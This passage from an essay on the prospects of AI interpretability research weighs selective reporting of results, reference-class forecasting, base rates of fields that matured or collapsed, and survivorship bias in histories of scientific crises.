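- Interventions and null tests are cheap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many null tests need no retraining. Some, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, cost a single run of the model or less.
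- AI agents can rerun an experiment if its code and weights are public, and can try it with other settings. The cancer biology project needed nearly four years per paper.

These advantages make errors easier to find, but they don't solve the problem of identifiability. If several explanations imply the same answers to every question an agent asks, the agent can't tell them apart by repeating those questions a thousand times.

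The models that interpretability researchers study also change quickly. AI companies replace their leading models within about a year, and a description of one model's neurons mostly doesn't apply to the next. Researchers can keep studying an old model if its weights are public, but the people who need explanations will be using newer ones. Geneticists, by contrast, can keep adding to what they know about a variant because the human genome will be much the same in 20 years.

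There is also no agreed measure of how correct an explanation is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using average error, but this depends on which questions researchers choose to ask, and no choice suits every purpose. The paper recommends that researchers report their choice so that readers can spot one that favours a particular explanation. Accuracy may not be enough either, because people can follow only a handful of interacting parts in their heads, so they might learn nothing from a correct explanation with 200 parts.

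AI also makes convincing mistakes cheaper to produce. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure how strongly a convincing result supports a claim by the likelihood ratio:

P(convincing result if the claim is true) / P(convincing result if the claim is false)

Suppose an analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time when a claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false. A convincing result is then 45 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses and reports only the best, a false claim has a 33% chance of producing at least one convincing result (1 − 0.98²⁰) and a true claim is almost certain to, so the ratio drops to about 3. If one claim in ten was true to begin with, a convincing result from a single planned analysis makes the claim 83% likely to be true, while a convincing result chosen as the best of 20 makes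 it only about 25% likely. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates in interpretability.

The paper's main example comes from brain imaging, where some systems use an image generator to reconstruct what a person saw. The generator can produce a realistic picture even if the brain scan contributes almost nothing. The group reanalysed one such study and rebuilt images from one set of decoded features alone. The images looked substantially different from the originals, yet a two-way identification test based on the same features gave about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A comparison of pixels was close to chance. Natural-language autoencoders might have a similar weakness, since a language model can write a fluent description whether or not the activation supports it.

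Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a null test of the entire procedure, including the choice of the best result. In interpretability, agents that try 20 analyses on the real model can easily run the same 20 on random models. Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that grading by an AI system adds no evidence unless the system draws on independent information. Whether agents help or harm interpretability therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers make them run the controls and record every attempt.

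### The outside view

In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum about judgement and decision-making. After a year, the members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar projects had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

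Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) tell this story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They distinguish the inside view, a forecast based on the details of one's own plan, from the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. They argue that people treat their problems as unique, neglect past statistics and become too optimistic. Kahneman later warned in *McKinsey Quarterly* that the near-perfect forecast in the story was surely a fluke. He said the outside view gives only a rough idea of the answer, and only if the reference class is properly chosen.

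Choosing a reference class is easier for railways than for sciences. *The outside view*, a chapter on forecasting, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that Bent Flyvbjerg has built a database of major projects for correcting such estimates. Those projects are obviously alike and have budgets and opening dates. Interpretability could belong with sciences that had many failed findings, with branches of machine learning, or with attempts to explain complex systems, and each class might have a different success rate.

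Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes at once, and its probability depends on which class a forecaster uses. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them, until interpretability is the only one left. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also affects most theories that don't define probability as a frequency.

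### An estimate from seven fields

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate from a short record. If s of n past cases succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considered every underlying success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Five of the seven fields in the table matured, so the estimate is 6/9, or 67%.

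| Cases used | Successes | Estimate | 95% range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, as classified | 5 of 7 | 67% | 35% to 91% |
| Brain imaging judged by its studies of traits instead | 4 of 7 | 56% | 24% to 84% |
| Psychology counted as matured | 6 of 7 | 78% | 47% to 97% |
| Programmes instead of fields | 2 of 7 | 33% | 9% to 65% |

Reclassifying one field moves the estimate by 11 percentage points, and counting programmes instead of fields halves it. The ranges are wide but still too narrow, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent, when many of the researchers had learned the same statistical habits.

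The 67% applies to a field maturing and the 33% to a programme holding up, so a forecaster has to decide whether interpretability is a field or a programme. The study of neural networks' internals looks like a field, since it includes people who disagree about nearly everything. Mechanistic interpretability looks more like a programme, because its members share a hard core of assumptions. A forecaster could reasonably expect the wider field to mature even if mechanistic interpretability fails.

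Even the number of programmes is partly arbitrary. The table has one entry for candidate genes and depression, but researchers used the same method on other traits, and a separate entry for each could add several more failures. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) raise the same problem when discussing whether the many discarded theories of the past are evidence against today's. They doubt that there is any neutral way to count theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were.

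A long list of failures can also mislead if they all happened in one part of a field. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) explains this with an example based on the philosopher Marc Lange's work. A company's ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years, so a new member might expect most of the board to be gone soon. But nine members may have served throughout while the tenth seat kept changing hands. Saatsi thinks this doesn't damage the usual argument from discarded theories, which concerns whether theories are true, not when they will be replaced. Forecasts about interpretability do concern the future, so the warning applies to them. Several of the field's failures involve ways of finding meaningful units in activations, from labelled neurons to SAEs. That record counts against the next proposal of this kind, but much less against, say, experiments that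 swap activations to find out what a component does.

### Sciences that left no crisis behind

The seven fields are also a biased sample, because famous crises come mostly from fields that survived them. Repeating 100 experiments takes money, journals and hundreds of willing researchers, which a dying field doesn't have. A field that recovers also has members who write its history and teach its mistakes to students.

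Some failures left much less behind. In the 1960s a few researchers claimed that chemicals from a trained animal's brain could pass its memories to another animal. First Things' *Memory transfer* quotes Collins and Pinch, who study how scientists settle disputes, as saying that the idea was "never quite disproved". People lost interest, the main experimenters lost their credibility, and researchers gave up the idea. It still wouldn't count as "failed" or "ended" in the table, because no published test had decisively refuted it. Ackermann studied the literature on two other failures: polywater, a supposed new form of water, and cold fusion. In both, the number of authors grew rapidly and then fell just as fast.

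Nobody knows how much more likely fields that mature are to end up in a table like this one, but a rough correction shows how much this bias could matter. The estimate of 67% means odds of two to one that a field will mature. If fields that mature are three times as likely to be included as fields that don't, dividing the odds by three gives a probability of 40%. If they are ten times as likely, the probability is 17%.

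Kang and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they did not select subfields for having had a crisis. By their main definition, 4,480 of the 28,504 subfields collapsed, or about 16%. That share depends heavily on the cut-off, and stricter ones gave 8% or 3%. A subfield can also lose its citations without being wrong, so these figures are not failure rates. The subfields were also built around the work of elite scientists.

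Their more useful result is that subfields collapsed less often when ideas had spread beyond closely connected groups of collaborators. Of the tenth of subfields whose ideas had spread most widely, 90.9% had avoided a collapse by age 20, compared with 77.5% of the tenth whose ideas had spread least. One of their examples is research on regrowing heart muscle with stem cells. An early paper drew nearly 500 citations within about five years, but its ideas did not spread to more distant groups, and other researchers could not replicate the findings. A funder could measure this spread in interpretability by checking how much of the work that cites a method comes from people with no connection to its inventors.
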